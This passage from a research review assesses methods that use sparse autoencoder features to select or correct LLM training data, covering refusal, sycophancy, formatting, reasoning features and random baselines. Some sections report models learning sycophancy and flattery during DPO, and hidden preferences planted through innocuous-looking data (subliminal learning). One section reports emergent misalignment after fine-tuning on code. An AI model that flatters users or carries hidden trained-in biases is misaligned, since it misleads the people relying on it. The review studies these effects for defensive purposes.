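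Token filtering did much better on formatting. In separate experiments on the original Dolci data, Bhalla and colleagues targeted one of five formatting habits at a time, such as bold type or emojis. Token filtering and reward shaping best restored formatting to its pre-DPO level, usually with little loss on OLMES. These habits occur at particular tokens, so a filter can remove them and leave the content intact.

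The choice of detector affected how much filtering changed other habits. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on dense activations, often responded to formatting in general, so using one to filter for bold type could also reduce tables and emojis. Filters based on SAE features were more selective but reduced the targeted habit by less. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the SAE splits one habit into several features, such as separate ones for bold type in Markdown and in LaTeX. A filter that uses only the Markdown feature would miss bold type in LaTeX. For a developer who wants to remove one habit and keep the others, a narrow but incomplete filter may still be better than a broad one.

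Filtering the data for only one stage of training may not be enough. Bhalla and colleagues removed the questionable fan fiction from the preference data by searching for text patterns, but DPO still increased the behaviour somewhat. When they adapted their analysis to SFT data, they found a larger group of similar examples. They attribute the increase to the model having already learned the behaviour before DPO, and to other preference pairs about fan fiction then strengthening it.

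To counter LMArena's votes against refusals, Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe response in only 8.9 per cent of the safety questions on RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25 per cent. After 1,000 swaps, the figure was 46.2 per cent, and scores on the other parts of the benchmark barely changed. Swapping is a stronger measure than removal because it trains the model to prefer refusals, whereas removing the pairs would only stop it from learning to avoid them. Swapping also depends more on the feature being accurate, because each mistaken swap turns a good label into a bad one.

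The 37 per cent gain in safety reported in the abstract is in percentage points. It applies to a reward model, which Movva and colleagues didn't use to train a chat model. A developer who already suspected a problem with refusals could probably have found similar pairs by asking a language model to label the dataset.

### Behaviours that resist correction

Filtering can't teach a model a behavior that the data lacks. Bhalla and colleagues wanted their four models to refuse harmful requests more often than before DPO. Only reward shaping did this fairly consistently without making the models refuse more harmless requests. Increasing its weight made them refuse more harmful requests but somewhat lowered their benchmark accuracy. The researchers dropped inoculation prompting from this experiment because it brought no consistent improvement.

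Bhalla and colleagues first tried to strengthen refusals by using activation steering on the chosen responses. But after training, the refusal direction had less effect on the model's behaviour, perhaps because the model had learned to compensate for the steering. Steering worked better on the rejected responses, some of which were refusals that the data trained the model to avoid.

The narrow habits were harder to change. The best correction reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for invented links. A habit such as flattering users about physics combines a topic with a manner of responding, and a correction aimed at one concept can't easily isolate the combination. A stronger correction only returned general sycophancy to about its level before DPO, and strengthening it further lowered benchmark scores. The preference data contained too little information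 about sycophancy for the correction to use.

A trait with a clear direction in the activations was much easier to adjust. When Bhalla and colleagues used reward shaping to make a model more playful, playfulness rose steadily with the weight of the correction, but benchmark scores fell roughly in proportion.

### Forecasting behaviour from average activations

All of these methods assume that the unwanted lesson is visible somewhere in the examples. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) study datasets where it isn't visible. Fine-tuning on innocent-looking data, even sequences of numbers, can give a model a preference for a particular animal or politician, an effect known as subliminal learning.

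Their method uses dense activations and no SAE. It runs the untrained model on the dataset and averages the activation at the last token of each example, which gives one vector $h^{(l)}$ for each layer $l$. Then it adds this vector to the model's activations while the model answers test questions:

$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\, h^{(l)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model starts naming pandas as its favourite animal, the forecast is that training on the data would have the same effect. The table gives the share of responses from Qwen3-14B that name each target, in per cent.

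| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are good. The one for Reagan is in the right direction but misses most of the change, and the one for New York is in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues picked the $\alpha$ between 0 and 8 that gave the best result, but a developer who hasn't trained the model yet can't know which result is best. If "best" means the highest rate, the forecast could never fall below the starting rate, because the range includes zero. That would explain the failure on New York.

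Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected any of the four biases, partly because people and language models had already screened the data to remove anything recognisably related to the targets. Still, this is the clearest case here in which activations contain information that a reader of the text would miss.

Wang and colleagues also tried to forecast emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses to 40.75 per cent of the test prompts. Training on insecure code raised this to 45.40 per cent, against a forecast of 44.85. Training on secure code raised it more, to 47.85 per cent, against a forecast of 45.05. The method correctly predicted that both datasets would make the model less safe and that secure code would have the larger effect. But it forecast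 a gap of only 0.2 percentage points between them, and the actual gap was 2.45.

The forecast for pandas took 449 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning, so it is a quick way to check a specific suspicion. But someone has to suspect a preference for pandas first, because an average of dense activations has no named parts to inspect. The forecast also doesn't identify which examples are responsible. Every example in the bias datasets carried the same hidden preference, and Wang and colleagues expect the task to be harder when biased examples are mixed with ordinary ones.

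## Whether the features measure what the selector assumes

Developers who favour examples that strongly activate a "geometry" feature assume that those examples involve geometry. The feature may instead respond to something that usually appears with geometry, such as diagrams, long problem statements or the word "triangle". The selected examples could still be useful, but the developers would be wrong about why, and the selection rule could fail on a data pool where geometry and these other properties occur separately.

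### When coverage follows length

Length is an obvious confound to check first. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 on Alpaca between a text's length and the number of features it activates, so length alone accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation in that number ($0.92^2$). They use this to explain why training on the longest responses works well, arguing that longer responses contain more features and therefore more to learn. But the correlation fits the reverse explanation equally well, that a rule that collects features works because it selects long texts.

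Such a correlation can arise without any difference in content. Suppose that 100 features each have a 0.5 per cent chance of activating on any token, whatever the topic. A text of 50 tokens then activates 22 of them on average, and a text of 400 tokens activates 87.

Under GreedSelect, these chance activations favour long texts. In this invented pool, the budget is two examples.

| Example | Tokens | Active features | GreedSelect |
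|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | geometry, digits, question, table | accept |
| B | 395 | geometry, digits, question | reject (adds nothing) |
| C | 390 | geometry, digits, question, quotation mark | accept |
| D | 60 | divisors, question | not reached |
| E | 50 | probability | not reached |

GreedSelect chooses A and C, two long geometry problems, and not the short problems about divisors and probability. Taking the two longest examples would give A and B. The SAE's only effect is to replace B with C, which has a quotation mark.

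A length-matched control would show whether the features add anything beyond length. The developer divides the pool into narrow length bands, counts how many examples the rule took from each band, and draws the same number from each at random. In the toy pool, the control could draw B in place of C. If models trained on the matched random subsets do as well as those trained on the selected subset, the features added nothing beyond length.

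Yang and colleagues compared their rules with selecting the longest instructions and the longest responses, which is not a length-matched control. If very long examples are less useful than fairly long ones, an SAE rule could beat both baselines just by choosing fairly long ones. Cui and colleagues came closer to a matched control by drawing a random subset under H-MSAE's length quotas, but most of H-MSAE's lead over that subset came from quality grades.

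### When "good reasoning" means a finished solution

A feature can also track the form of a solution. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) used rewards that GRPO had already produced to look for features of good reasoning in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They took 1,000 solutions that scored at least 2 and 1,000 that scored at most 0.5 from a public collection of rollouts with rewards between −1 and 3. They removed repetitive text and refusals so that the low-reward group would contain real attempts. They then trained a JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these solutions.

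Nagilla and colleagues measured how well the features separate the two groups using the silhouette score, which compares each solution's distance to its own group with its distance to the other. A score of 0 means the groups overlap, and 1 means they are compact and far apart. With all the features, the score was 0.005. When they kept only the features that individually distinguished the groups and drew the result as a map, the score rose to 0.79. But they had used the labels to choose those features and then measured the separation on the same solutions, so the higher score is weak evidence that the features would separate new ones.

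The groups also differed in ways that have little to do with reasoning. The median length was 1,211 words for high-reward solutions and 453 for low-reward ones. Of the high-reward solutions, 99 per cent had a boxed final answer and 100 per cent properly closed the reasoning section, compared with 69 and 83 per cent of the low-reward ones. Nagilla and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers that don't use the model's activations. The table gives each classifier's AUC.

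| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and short phrases | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits or words that mark structure and answers | 0.83 |
| Length, closed reasoning section and boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

On solutions held out from training, the word classifier's AUC was 0.75, so the text alone could separate the groups fairly well without an SAE. Nagilla and colleagues also tried a public SAE trained on ordinary text, and it didn't separate the groups. Even the 50 features that differed most between the groups gave a silhouette score of only 0.02. They conclude that the 0.79 came from fitting an SAE to these particular solutions, and that this SAE mostly picked up whether a solution was complete.

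The first conclusion is better supported than the second. If completeness explained most of the difference, removing the words that mark structure and answers should have lowered the word classifier's score, but the score barely changed. The AUC of 0.70 for the three structural cues also has an uncertainty of ±0.20. Nagilla and colleagues don't report the direct test, which would compare finished solutions only with other finished solutions of similar length. There was enough data for this, since about 690 of the low-reward solutions contained a boxed answer.

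A selection rule based on these features might still be useful, because an unfinished solution is a poor example to imitate. But a text search for a boxed answer would filter out unfinished solutions about as well and takes almost no compute. SAEPO's features could also reflect completion rather than correctness, because it contrasts correct rollouts with incorrect ones, and correct ones are probably finished more often. The editing experiment by Zhao and colleagues partly addresses this concern, because it changed single steps and left the rest of the rollout alone.

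### Testing "reasoning features"

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind MoNA) tested features that seem to represent reasoning. They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it is much more active on reasoning than on other text, stays inactive on other text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and stays active when the reasoning is reworded without changing its logic.

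They begin with a simplified argument for why an SAE might learn the phrases instead. Suppose that the activation on a reasoning text is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is a random vector of length about one, spread over $k-1$ other directions. It stands for the many ways of wording and arranging the same reasoning. Even if the dictionary contains exactly these $k$ directions, the L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$ moves every strength towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes those that are smaller than that. The expected squared strength left in the varied part is at most

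$$b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard bell curve. Take $a = 1$, $b = 3$, 900 other directions and $\lambda = 0.6$. The varied part has nine times the squared length of the cue, but its typical strength in any one direction is only $3/\sqrt{900} = 0.1$. The penalty leaves the cue with a strength of 0.7. For the varied part $u = 3$, so at most 0.3 per cent of its squared length survives.

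This argument assumes that reasoning texts share only the cue. But a trained SAE could learn a direction for a recurring kind of reasoning step. Ma and colleagues present the argument only as motivation for their experiments, though they also prove a version for TopK.

Ma and colleagues compared two sets of reasoning texts, one mathematical and one general, with ordinary web text. They cut every text into pieces of 64 tokens, so length can't explain the differences. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose maximum activation differed most between reasoning and web text. Earlier studies had identified reasoning features this way.

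Ma and colleagues then inserted the tokens most associated with each feature into the web text, usually two or three words or short phrases. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features, depending on the combination, became noticeably more active, meaning by at least a fifth of a standard deviation. Features could easily fail this test, because that threshold is low and the researchers counted the strongest response among several ways of inserting the tokens. With a threshold of 0.8 standard deviations, the range for the three main models was still 23 to 66 per cent.

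For features that didn't respond to the inserted tokens, the language model Gemini 3 Pro looked at what activated each one, proposed an explanation, and tested it by writing non-reasoning texts meant to activate the feature and rewording reasoning texts to leave it inactive. Ma and colleagues tested 248 features, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. They classified 236 with high confidence as responding to something else. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

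It is striking that none of the 248 features passed, but the test is severe. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. The main experiments don't run the same search on a feature with an agreed meaning, so it's unclear how many features of any sort would pass. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. Information about reasoning may be spread over many features.

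The consequences depend on what the selector is meant to find. A "geometry" feature that responds to the word "triangle" still identifies geometry problems fairly well, because the word rarely appears anywhere else. Words such as "wait" and "therefore" are much weaker evidence of reasoning, especially in model-generated training data, where the model may have learned to write "wait" without reconsidering anything. A rule that favours "reasoning features" would rank such text above a terse but correct proof.

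### Encoding passages instead of tokens

One response is to train a different kind of SAE. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages a model's activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding them, so the SAE has to represent the passage as a whole. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs this average. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of a neighbouring passage, which should favour information the two passages share over their exact wording.

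They tested the SAEs on five relations, including planning, induction and backtracking (giving up one approach and trying another). For each relation, they picked the most selective feature, fixed its threshold, and applied it to new passages. Then they removed the cue words but kept the relation. Mean-Chunk still detected backtracking in 66 per cent of these passages, against under 5 per cent for each of the token-level SAEs. On the original passages, which included the cue words, one of the token-level SAEs was the best detector, as one would expect if it relied on them.

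The failures that Ma and colleagues found came at least partly from encoding one token at a time. Most of Mean-Chunk's features still failed, though. In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8 per cent of Mean-Chunk's represented a concept that didn't reduce to a surface pattern, compared with 17.2 per cent for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Wang and colleagues also didn't use their SAEs to select training data. H-MSAE and MASS, which encode one vector per example, may share some of Mean-Chunk's advantage, and removing cue words would be a good way to test this.

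### Two dictionaries, two subsets

Even if its features are accurate, a dictionary may be only one of several ways to divide up the same activations. Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, but one has a single feature for geometry and the other has separate features for triangles and circles. The pool contains a long problem about triangles, a shorter one about circles and a still shorter one about divisors, and the budget is two problems. With the first dictionary, GreedSelect takes the triangle problem, rejects the circle problem because geometry is already covered, and takes the divisor problem. With the second, it takes the triangle and circle problems.

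Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often different SAEs learn the same features. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of activations and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They paired the two SAEs' features one to one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature counts as a strict match if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B.

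| SAE type | Training tokens | Same partner in both pairings | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The smaller SAEs still preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the large one, especially at 25 million tokens or more, so a low reconstruction error is not evidence that another SAE would find the same features. Features matched as partners across SAEs can also respond to different things. In one pair, the small SAE's feature responded to medical topics such as cancer, and its partner in the large SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code.

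This matters for IRDS because Li and colleagues trained each of their BatchTopK SAEs on about 20 million tokens of mathematics problems. These problems vary less than web text, so the features may be more stable than the table suggests. Yang and colleagues used 10 billion tokens, far more than any SAE in the comparison was trained on.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data but did not test different random starting weights. Their SAEs probably started from the same weights, because in two of the three published examples of matched pairs, both features have the same index number in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely by chance. Different starting weights might produce fewer matches. Paulo and Belrose, whom Ghosh and colleagues cite, found that SAEs trained on the same data from different starting weights learn substantially different features.

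A subset chosen with one dictionary is therefore one of several possible subsets. Yang and colleagues got similar scores when they replaced their SAE with a public one, but we can't tell from the scores whether the two SAEs chose the same examples. If they chose different ones, the individual examples matter less than an account of the selected features would suggest. Repeating the training on a single subset doesn't capture this variation. To measure it, a developer would have to train several SAEs, select a subset with each, and compare the subsets and the resulting models.

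### What grouping features can repair

Grouping related features, as IRDS does, is a sensible way to handle split concepts. If the features for triangles and circles belong to one geometry group, the two dictionaries in the example lead to the same choice. Some evidence suggests that groups are more stable than their members. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the features that changed with the starting point carried little information and lay in small subspaces that did recur.

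Li and colleagues report that the most important directions in their three separately trained SAEs, each for a different model, received the same labels: geometry, divisor counting, polynomial roots and multiple-choice questions. This agreement across models is encouraging, but directions with the same broad label can still rank individual problems quite differently.

Grouping features helps less with confounds, because IRDS groups features that are active on the same problems, and confounded concepts usually appear in the same problems. If geometry problems usually include diagram code, the features for both are likely to end up in one group. That group may be easier to reproduce than a single feature but still not distinguish geometry from diagram code.

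### Can surface properties predict the selection?

To check for surface confounds, Li and colleagues ran a linear regression that used six properties of a problem's text to predict whether IRDS had selected it. The properties were the numbers of characters, words and equations, and the densities of LaTeX commands, digits and operators. Together, they explained 1.7 per cent of the variation in selection for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.4 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 0.5 per cent for Llama.

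A regression on a yes-or-no outcome rarely explains much of the variance. If lengths followed a bell curve and a rule took the longest fifth of the pool, length would explain only about 49 per cent of the variance in selection. Even by that standard, 2.4 per cent is low. The selected problems were 51 characters longer than the pool average for Qwen3-4B and 14 characters shorter for Llama. IRDS is clearly not a length rule, which makes sense because it averages feature strengths over tokens instead of counting active features. Nobody has reported the same regression for GreedSelect, where a strong link with length seems much more likely.

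The regression can't rule out every surface explanation, because a linear model would miss, for example, a preference for problems of medium length. The paper's main text also lists multiple-choice format among the six properties, but the published results don't include it. This omission matters because the leading direction for Qwen3-4B depends mainly on the multiple-choice group.

Li and colleagues also tested whether features depend on a few tokens. They compared 200 problems from the top of the IRDS ranking with 200 from the bottom and identified the 20 features that differed most. For each feature, the 50 tokens that activated it most accounted for no more than 1 per cent of its total activation, so these features don't depend on a short list of words. However, all 20 were active on all 400 problems, so they are very probably among the near-universal features that IRDS drops before selection.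 If so, the check provides little evidence about the features that IRDS uses.

In another test, shuffling the verifier's results among the problems almost completely changed the coverage metric's leading directions. This confirms that the metric depends on which problems the model fails, but it doesn't test whether the group labels are accurate.

### What interventions establish

Changing a feature inside the model provides causal evidence that a correlation can't. When IGDS doubles the strength of a feature and accuracy rises, the feature's direction must influence the answers. But this tests the decoder direction, which changes what the model writes, while a selector relies on the encoder, which determines when the feature is active. Ma and colleagues point out that amplifying a "wait" feature could make a model write "wait" more often and so change its answers, even if the feature doesn't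 represent reconsidering. A gain in accuracy is therefore a good reason to study a feature, but it doesn't prove that the feature's label is correct.

Ma and colleagues also amplified three of their candidate features in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent. Their abstract describes the changes as minimal, but the first two drops are large. The drops don't show that the features are irrelevant to reasoning, because Ma and colleagues added twice each feature's maximum strength. That is far more than in IGDS, and it might disrupt the model whatever the feature represents.

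For IRDS, Li and colleagues pushed the activations of Qwen3-1.7B along each of the 256 directions in the coverage metric. Many changed the model's output, and the direction ranked 71st had the largest effect, which supports their decision to keep all 256 instead of only the leading ones. The effects were almost identical before and after the model was trained (a correlation of 1.00), so they give no evidence that training on the selected problems changed these directions.

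Editing the examples instead of the model tests a selector more directly. A developer could rewrite a divisor problem without its usual vocabulary, then write a problem on another topic that uses that vocabulary, keeping both the same length as the original. If the feature group is active on the first and inactive on the second, it tracks divisors. The reverse result would mean that the selector has been choosing problems by their words.

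## Comparisons with random selection and dense representations

A selector that uses SAE features has to outperform both random selection and selection based on the model's dense activations, because random selection takes almost no compute and dense activations are available without training an SAE. A feature may therefore not be worth computing even if its label is accurate.

### Why random selection is hard to beat

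Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) challenge data selection methods in the subtitle of *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*: "Random selection is almost all you need." Cui and colleagues cite a later study, *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for the milder claim that sophisticated selectors don't always beat random selection at large scale.

Their own experiments with H-MSAE are a newer, fairly large test. Each method selected 50,000 examples from the Tulu 3 pool, and the table gives the average benchmark score after one training run.

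| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | 43.02 | 54.23 | 51.30 |
| Random | 43.33 | 55.54 | 57.33 |
| DEITA | 44.10 | 55.18 | 57.72 |
| #InsTag | 43.80 | 57.06 | 58.82 |
| MIG | 45.32 | 57.39 | 60.63 |
| H-MSAE | 46.31 | 58.18 | 61.61 |
| All 939,000 examples | 44.68 | 57.15 | 56.51 |

H-MSAE scores 2.6 to 4.3 points higher than random selection. ZIP scores lower than random selection on every model, while DEITA scores lower on one model and less than a point higher on the others.

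Random selection does well partly because it preserves variety. Cui and colleagues measured the effective rank of each subset, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the examples' embeddings vary. The random subset had an effective rank of 156.1, compared with 154.1 for #InsTag, 150.1 for DEITA and 149.1 for MIG. Only the H-MSAE subset had a higher rank, at 158.2. A large random sample has about the same mix of topics as the pool, so selecting for diversity can improve on it only a little. Selecting for something else usually reduces variety, and the chosen examples have to be better in other ways to compensate.

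Random selection also beats some popular rules in reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues found that ranking problems by token length did worse than random selection on both Qwen models with subsets of 10, 20 and 30 per cent.

### How a comparison can flatter a selector

When the subset is small, the result of a comparison with random selection depends heavily on which random examples are drawn. Suppose a tenth of the pool is useless. A random subset of 100 contains 10 useless examples on average, but one draw could easily contain 5 and another 15. In a random subset of 50,000, the share of useless examples will almost always be within half a percentage point of 10 per cent.

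Small subsets also allow little training, so other choices can matter as much as the data. When Swift and Psounis trained SmolLM3 3B on 100 random examples, switching from a decaying to a constant learning rate raised the harmonic mean of its two scores by 0.85 points, from 2.77 to 3.62. Their feature-based method beat random selection by 1.41 points with the decaying rate and 1.12 with the constant one. The differences in their ablations were even smaller. Removing the random feature, removing the entropy term and averaging over tokens each lowered the win rate from 2.24 to 1.96 per cent, a difference of less than one prompt in 300.

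Yang and colleagues trained for 15 epochs on a subset of 1,000 examples. The same amount of training would allow one pass through 15,000 random examples, which is the fairer baseline if the aim is to save computation. A random subset of 1,000 is the right baseline only if examples are scarce, for instance because people have to check each one.

Subsets with the same number of examples can provide different amounts of training. Cui and colleagues pack several short conversations into each training sequence, so a subset with more text produces more updates per epoch. H-MSAE's quotas lead to the selection of longer examples. Suppose half the pool has 200 tokens per example and half has 800. A random subset of 100 would have about 50,000 tokens, while a subset chosen with quotas proportional to length would have 20 short examples and 80 long ones, or 68,000 tokens. That is 36 per cent more text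 over the same number of epochs. In their component ablations, Cui and colleagues avoid this difference by training every version for 256 steps, but the table above comes from runs of three epochs.

Perhaps the most common weakness in these comparisons is relying on single training runs. Suppose that selection has no effect and that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. A team that tries five versions of its method once each and reports the best will beat a single run on randomly selected data five times out of six, and the average difference will be 1.16 points.

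The random run on Qwen3-8B scored 66.74 on MMLU, while every other run on that model, including the one on the full dataset, scored between 77.5 and 78.3. It also scored 70.43 on GSM8K, almost ten points below the next-lowest run. Something probably went wrong in training or in reading the answers. If the random run had matched H-MSAE on those two tests, H-MSAE's overall lead would have been 2.2 points instead of 4.3.

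Repeating runs can widen or narrow a lead. On Qwen3-4B, H-MSAE's lead over MIG grew from 0.79 points in a single run to 1.56 over three runs, while on Qwen3-8B it shrank from 0.98 to 0.62.

### SAE features compared with hidden states

Comparing against random selection tests whether selection helps, but it can't show whether the SAE is responsible. Testing that requires running the same method on the dense activations or gradients that the SAE decomposes. Jing and colleagues ran this comparison for both halves of SAERL on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The second column leaves out AIME, where one extra solved problem can noticeably raise the average.

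| Version | Six benchmarks | Without AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all data | 49.5 | 53.4 |
| Selection by hidden-state gradients | 50.8 | 53.6 |
| Selection by SAE gradients | 52.4 | 55.5 |
| Curriculum from hidden states | 50.3 | 53.7 |
| Curriculum from SAE features | 52.5 | 55.0 |

Half of the SAE curriculum's 2.2-point lead over the hidden-state version comes from solving two more AIME problems. But most of the hidden-state versions' advantage over GRPO also comes from AIME. On the other five benchmarks, they beat GRPO by only 0.2 and 0.3 points, while the SAE versions beat it by 2.2 and 1.6. This is some of the best evidence that the sparse decomposition itself helps.

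The comparison of gradients also controls for a filter that doesn't use features. SAERL drops problems that the small model always solves and keeps those it never solves. Both steps depend only on the verifier, so a hidden-state version should make the same choices. Comparing SAERL with ordinary GRPO doesn't separate the effect of this filter from the effect of the features. Comparing it with a random subset that uses the same filter would, but Jing and colleagues don't include one.

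The SAERL paper also doesn't report how many problems the hidden-state version kept, which matters because of the similarity threshold. SAERL compares vectors of 256 non-negative numbers. If those were the absolute values of independent draws from a normal distribution, two unrelated problems would have a cosine similarity of about 0.64. If the signs were kept, as in an ordinary gradient, the similarity would be about zero. The same threshold would therefore remove many more problems in SAE space, and the two versions might differ mainly in how many problems they keep.

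The table also doesn't show the spread between runs. Jing and colleagues trained with three seeds for a chart of SAERL's main result, but they report a single value for each hidden-state version.

GAINRL, a separate method that orders problems by the angles between their hidden-state vectors, also came close to SAERL at a larger scale. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model it did no better than GRPO. On the 7-billion-parameter model it scored 61.4, compared with 61.9 for SAERL, and most of that gap comes from one small competition set, AMC. It reached the target scores in 250 steps on average, compared with 223 for SAERL.

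SAE features should be compared with simple measurements of the text, such as length, as well as with hidden states. To find out which inputs help to predict difficulty, Jing and colleagues trained a second predictor and ranked its inputs by usefulness. The ranking is not evidence that an SAE feature is more useful than a character count. SAE features took 97 of the top 100 places and simple measurements took the other three, but 960 of the 986 inputs are SAE features, so a random ranking would also give them about 97.

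### Why the dense test in IRDS is harder to read

In a similar test on IRDS, Li and colleagues replaced the 256 feature groups with 256 numbers compressed from the model's dense gradients. This lowered the score by 4.5 points on Qwen3-4B, 2.1 on Qwen3-1.7B and 1.1 on Llama.

This swap replaces sparse feature groups, which describe activations, with a dense representation of gradients. Activations reflect what a problem contains, while gradients reflect how training on it would change the model. The drop could therefore come from losing sparsity, losing information about content, or both. Compressing dense activations to 256 numbers would isolate the effect of losing sparsity. Jing and colleagues' comparisons are less ambiguous because they compare gradients with gradients and activations with activations.

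Full IRDS also has its own gradient coordinates, so it uses both kinds of information while the dense version uses one. A fairer comparison is with the version of IRDS without gradients, which leads the dense version by only 1.7, 0.9 and 0.4 points on the three models. Each score comes from one training run, so none of these leads is convincing alone.

The dense version of IRDS beats random selection by 6.3 points on Qwen3-4B and 5.6 on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 10.8 and 7.7 for full IRDS. More than half of the benefit on the Qwen models therefore doesn't require an SAE. Similarly, a dense autoencoder provided most of SAEPO's gain.

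The case for an SAE is even weaker when a developer already knows which concept to look for. For each trait they had planted, Bhalla and colleagues used labelled examples to compute a single direction in the dense activations, which detected the trait almost perfectly. An SAE is more useful when nobody has labelled the concept or thought to look for it, as in coverage-based selection, which needs a description of every topic in the pool.

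### What happened when another team ran IRDS

Jing and colleagues included IRDS as a baseline, in the only independent test of the method covered here. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it scored 50.1, compared with 49.5 for ordinary GRPO. Almost all of that gain comes from solving one more AIME problem. The average across the other five benchmarks rose by about 0.1 points. IRDS reached the target scores in 500 steps on average, compared with 537 for GRPO.

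Researchers who rerun a competing method can understate its performance even without bias. Jing and colleagues give no settings for their IRDS run, so readers can't tell how large the subset was, whether the run included the gradient coordinates or which SAE supplied the features. Li and colleagues trained their SAE on mathematics problems. Jing and colleagues had already trained an SAE for this model on educational web pages and Wikipedia, and its features may be worse at separating one kind of problem from another.

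Jing and colleagues also trained for longer, 900 steps compared with about 126 in the original IRDS runs. If they kept a fifth of DeepMath, that would be about 5.6 passes through the subset, which leaves more time for IRDS's fixed difficulty weights to go out of date.

The baselines also differ, since Li and colleagues compared IRDS with a random fifth of the pool, while Jing and colleagues compared it with the whole pool, which supplies mostly new problems over 900 steps. IRDS could beat a random fifth and still only match the whole pool. The rerun is therefore weak evidence that IRDS doesn't work, but it shows that four-point gains don't always carry over to another model, dataset and training schedule.

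The same caution applies to the baselines in other papers. Li and colleagues implemented the part of DEPO that selects data before training but not the part that operates during training. Swift and Psounis ran GRAPE without its option to generate and score new responses, because that would have taken too much computation. Either published method might have done better than the version in the table.

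### What the features cost

An SAE requires anywhere from a few minutes to several weeks of GPU time. The figures below are in GPU-hours on different types of GPU, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Pool | Training the SAE | Other selection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-MSAE | 939,000 conversations | under 0.1 | 7.3 |
| IRDS, Qwen3-4B | 40,309 problems | 3.6 | 52.4 |
| SAERL, small models | 103,022 problems | 468 | about 34 |

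H-MSAE's SAE needs so little compute because it encodes one vector per conversation. IRDS encodes every token but trains on only about 20 million of them. Jing and colleagues used 80 gigabytes of text, probably about a thousand times as much as IRDS, and trained two SAEs, one for 116 GPU-hours and the other for 352.

Applying an existing SAE takes little time. SAERL encoded its whole pool in about one GPU-hour. In the reinforcement learning methods, rollouts and gradients account for most of the remaining compute. Without the quality grades, H-MSAE would take about 3 hours and 20 minutes, and it scored 60.54 on Qwen3-8B, nearly matching MIG's 60.63 in about a tenth of the time.

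Li and colleagues report that IRDS uses 56.0 GPU-hours, compared with under 0.01 for random selection and 46.3 for ranking problems by token length. Random selection is the more useful reference. The token-length figure makes IRDS look only slightly more compute-intensive than a much simpler rule, but counting tokens needs no GPU, and Li and colleagues don't explain the figure.

A stricter test gives random selection the same total compute as IRDS. IRDS used about 122 GPU-hours in all, including about 66 to train Qwen3-4B on a fifth of the pool. The same compute would be enough to train on a random 37 per cent of the pool. A random 30 per cent scored 58.0, and the trend suggests about 59 for 37 per cent, still well below the 67.0 for IRDS. On Llama, a random 30 per cent scored 22.4 and IRDS with 20 per cent scored 22.6, so the extra compute brought almost no improvement.

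Selecting a very small subset can take much longer than training on it. Swift and Psounis spent about six and a half hours processing UltraChat to choose 100 examples for at most four training updates. GRAPE took about 14.5 hours. A much smaller filter model may reduce this time. On SmolLM3, features from a 270-million-parameter Gemma model gave a harmonic mean of 3.90, compared with 4.18 for features from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and 2.77 for random selection.

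Researchers who use a public SAE don't have to train their own. Swift and Psounis used one from Gemma Scope 2, a collection for Google's Gemma 3 models. Jing and colleagues point to Qwen-Scope (2026), a collection for Qwen models that was released after they had started training their own SAEs. Public SAEs don't always come with usable labels; for example, the descriptions in the Gemma experiments were mostly unverified. Any method that uses a model's activations requires access to its weights, so it can't be applied to models available only through an API, though these models can still be trained on data selected with another model.

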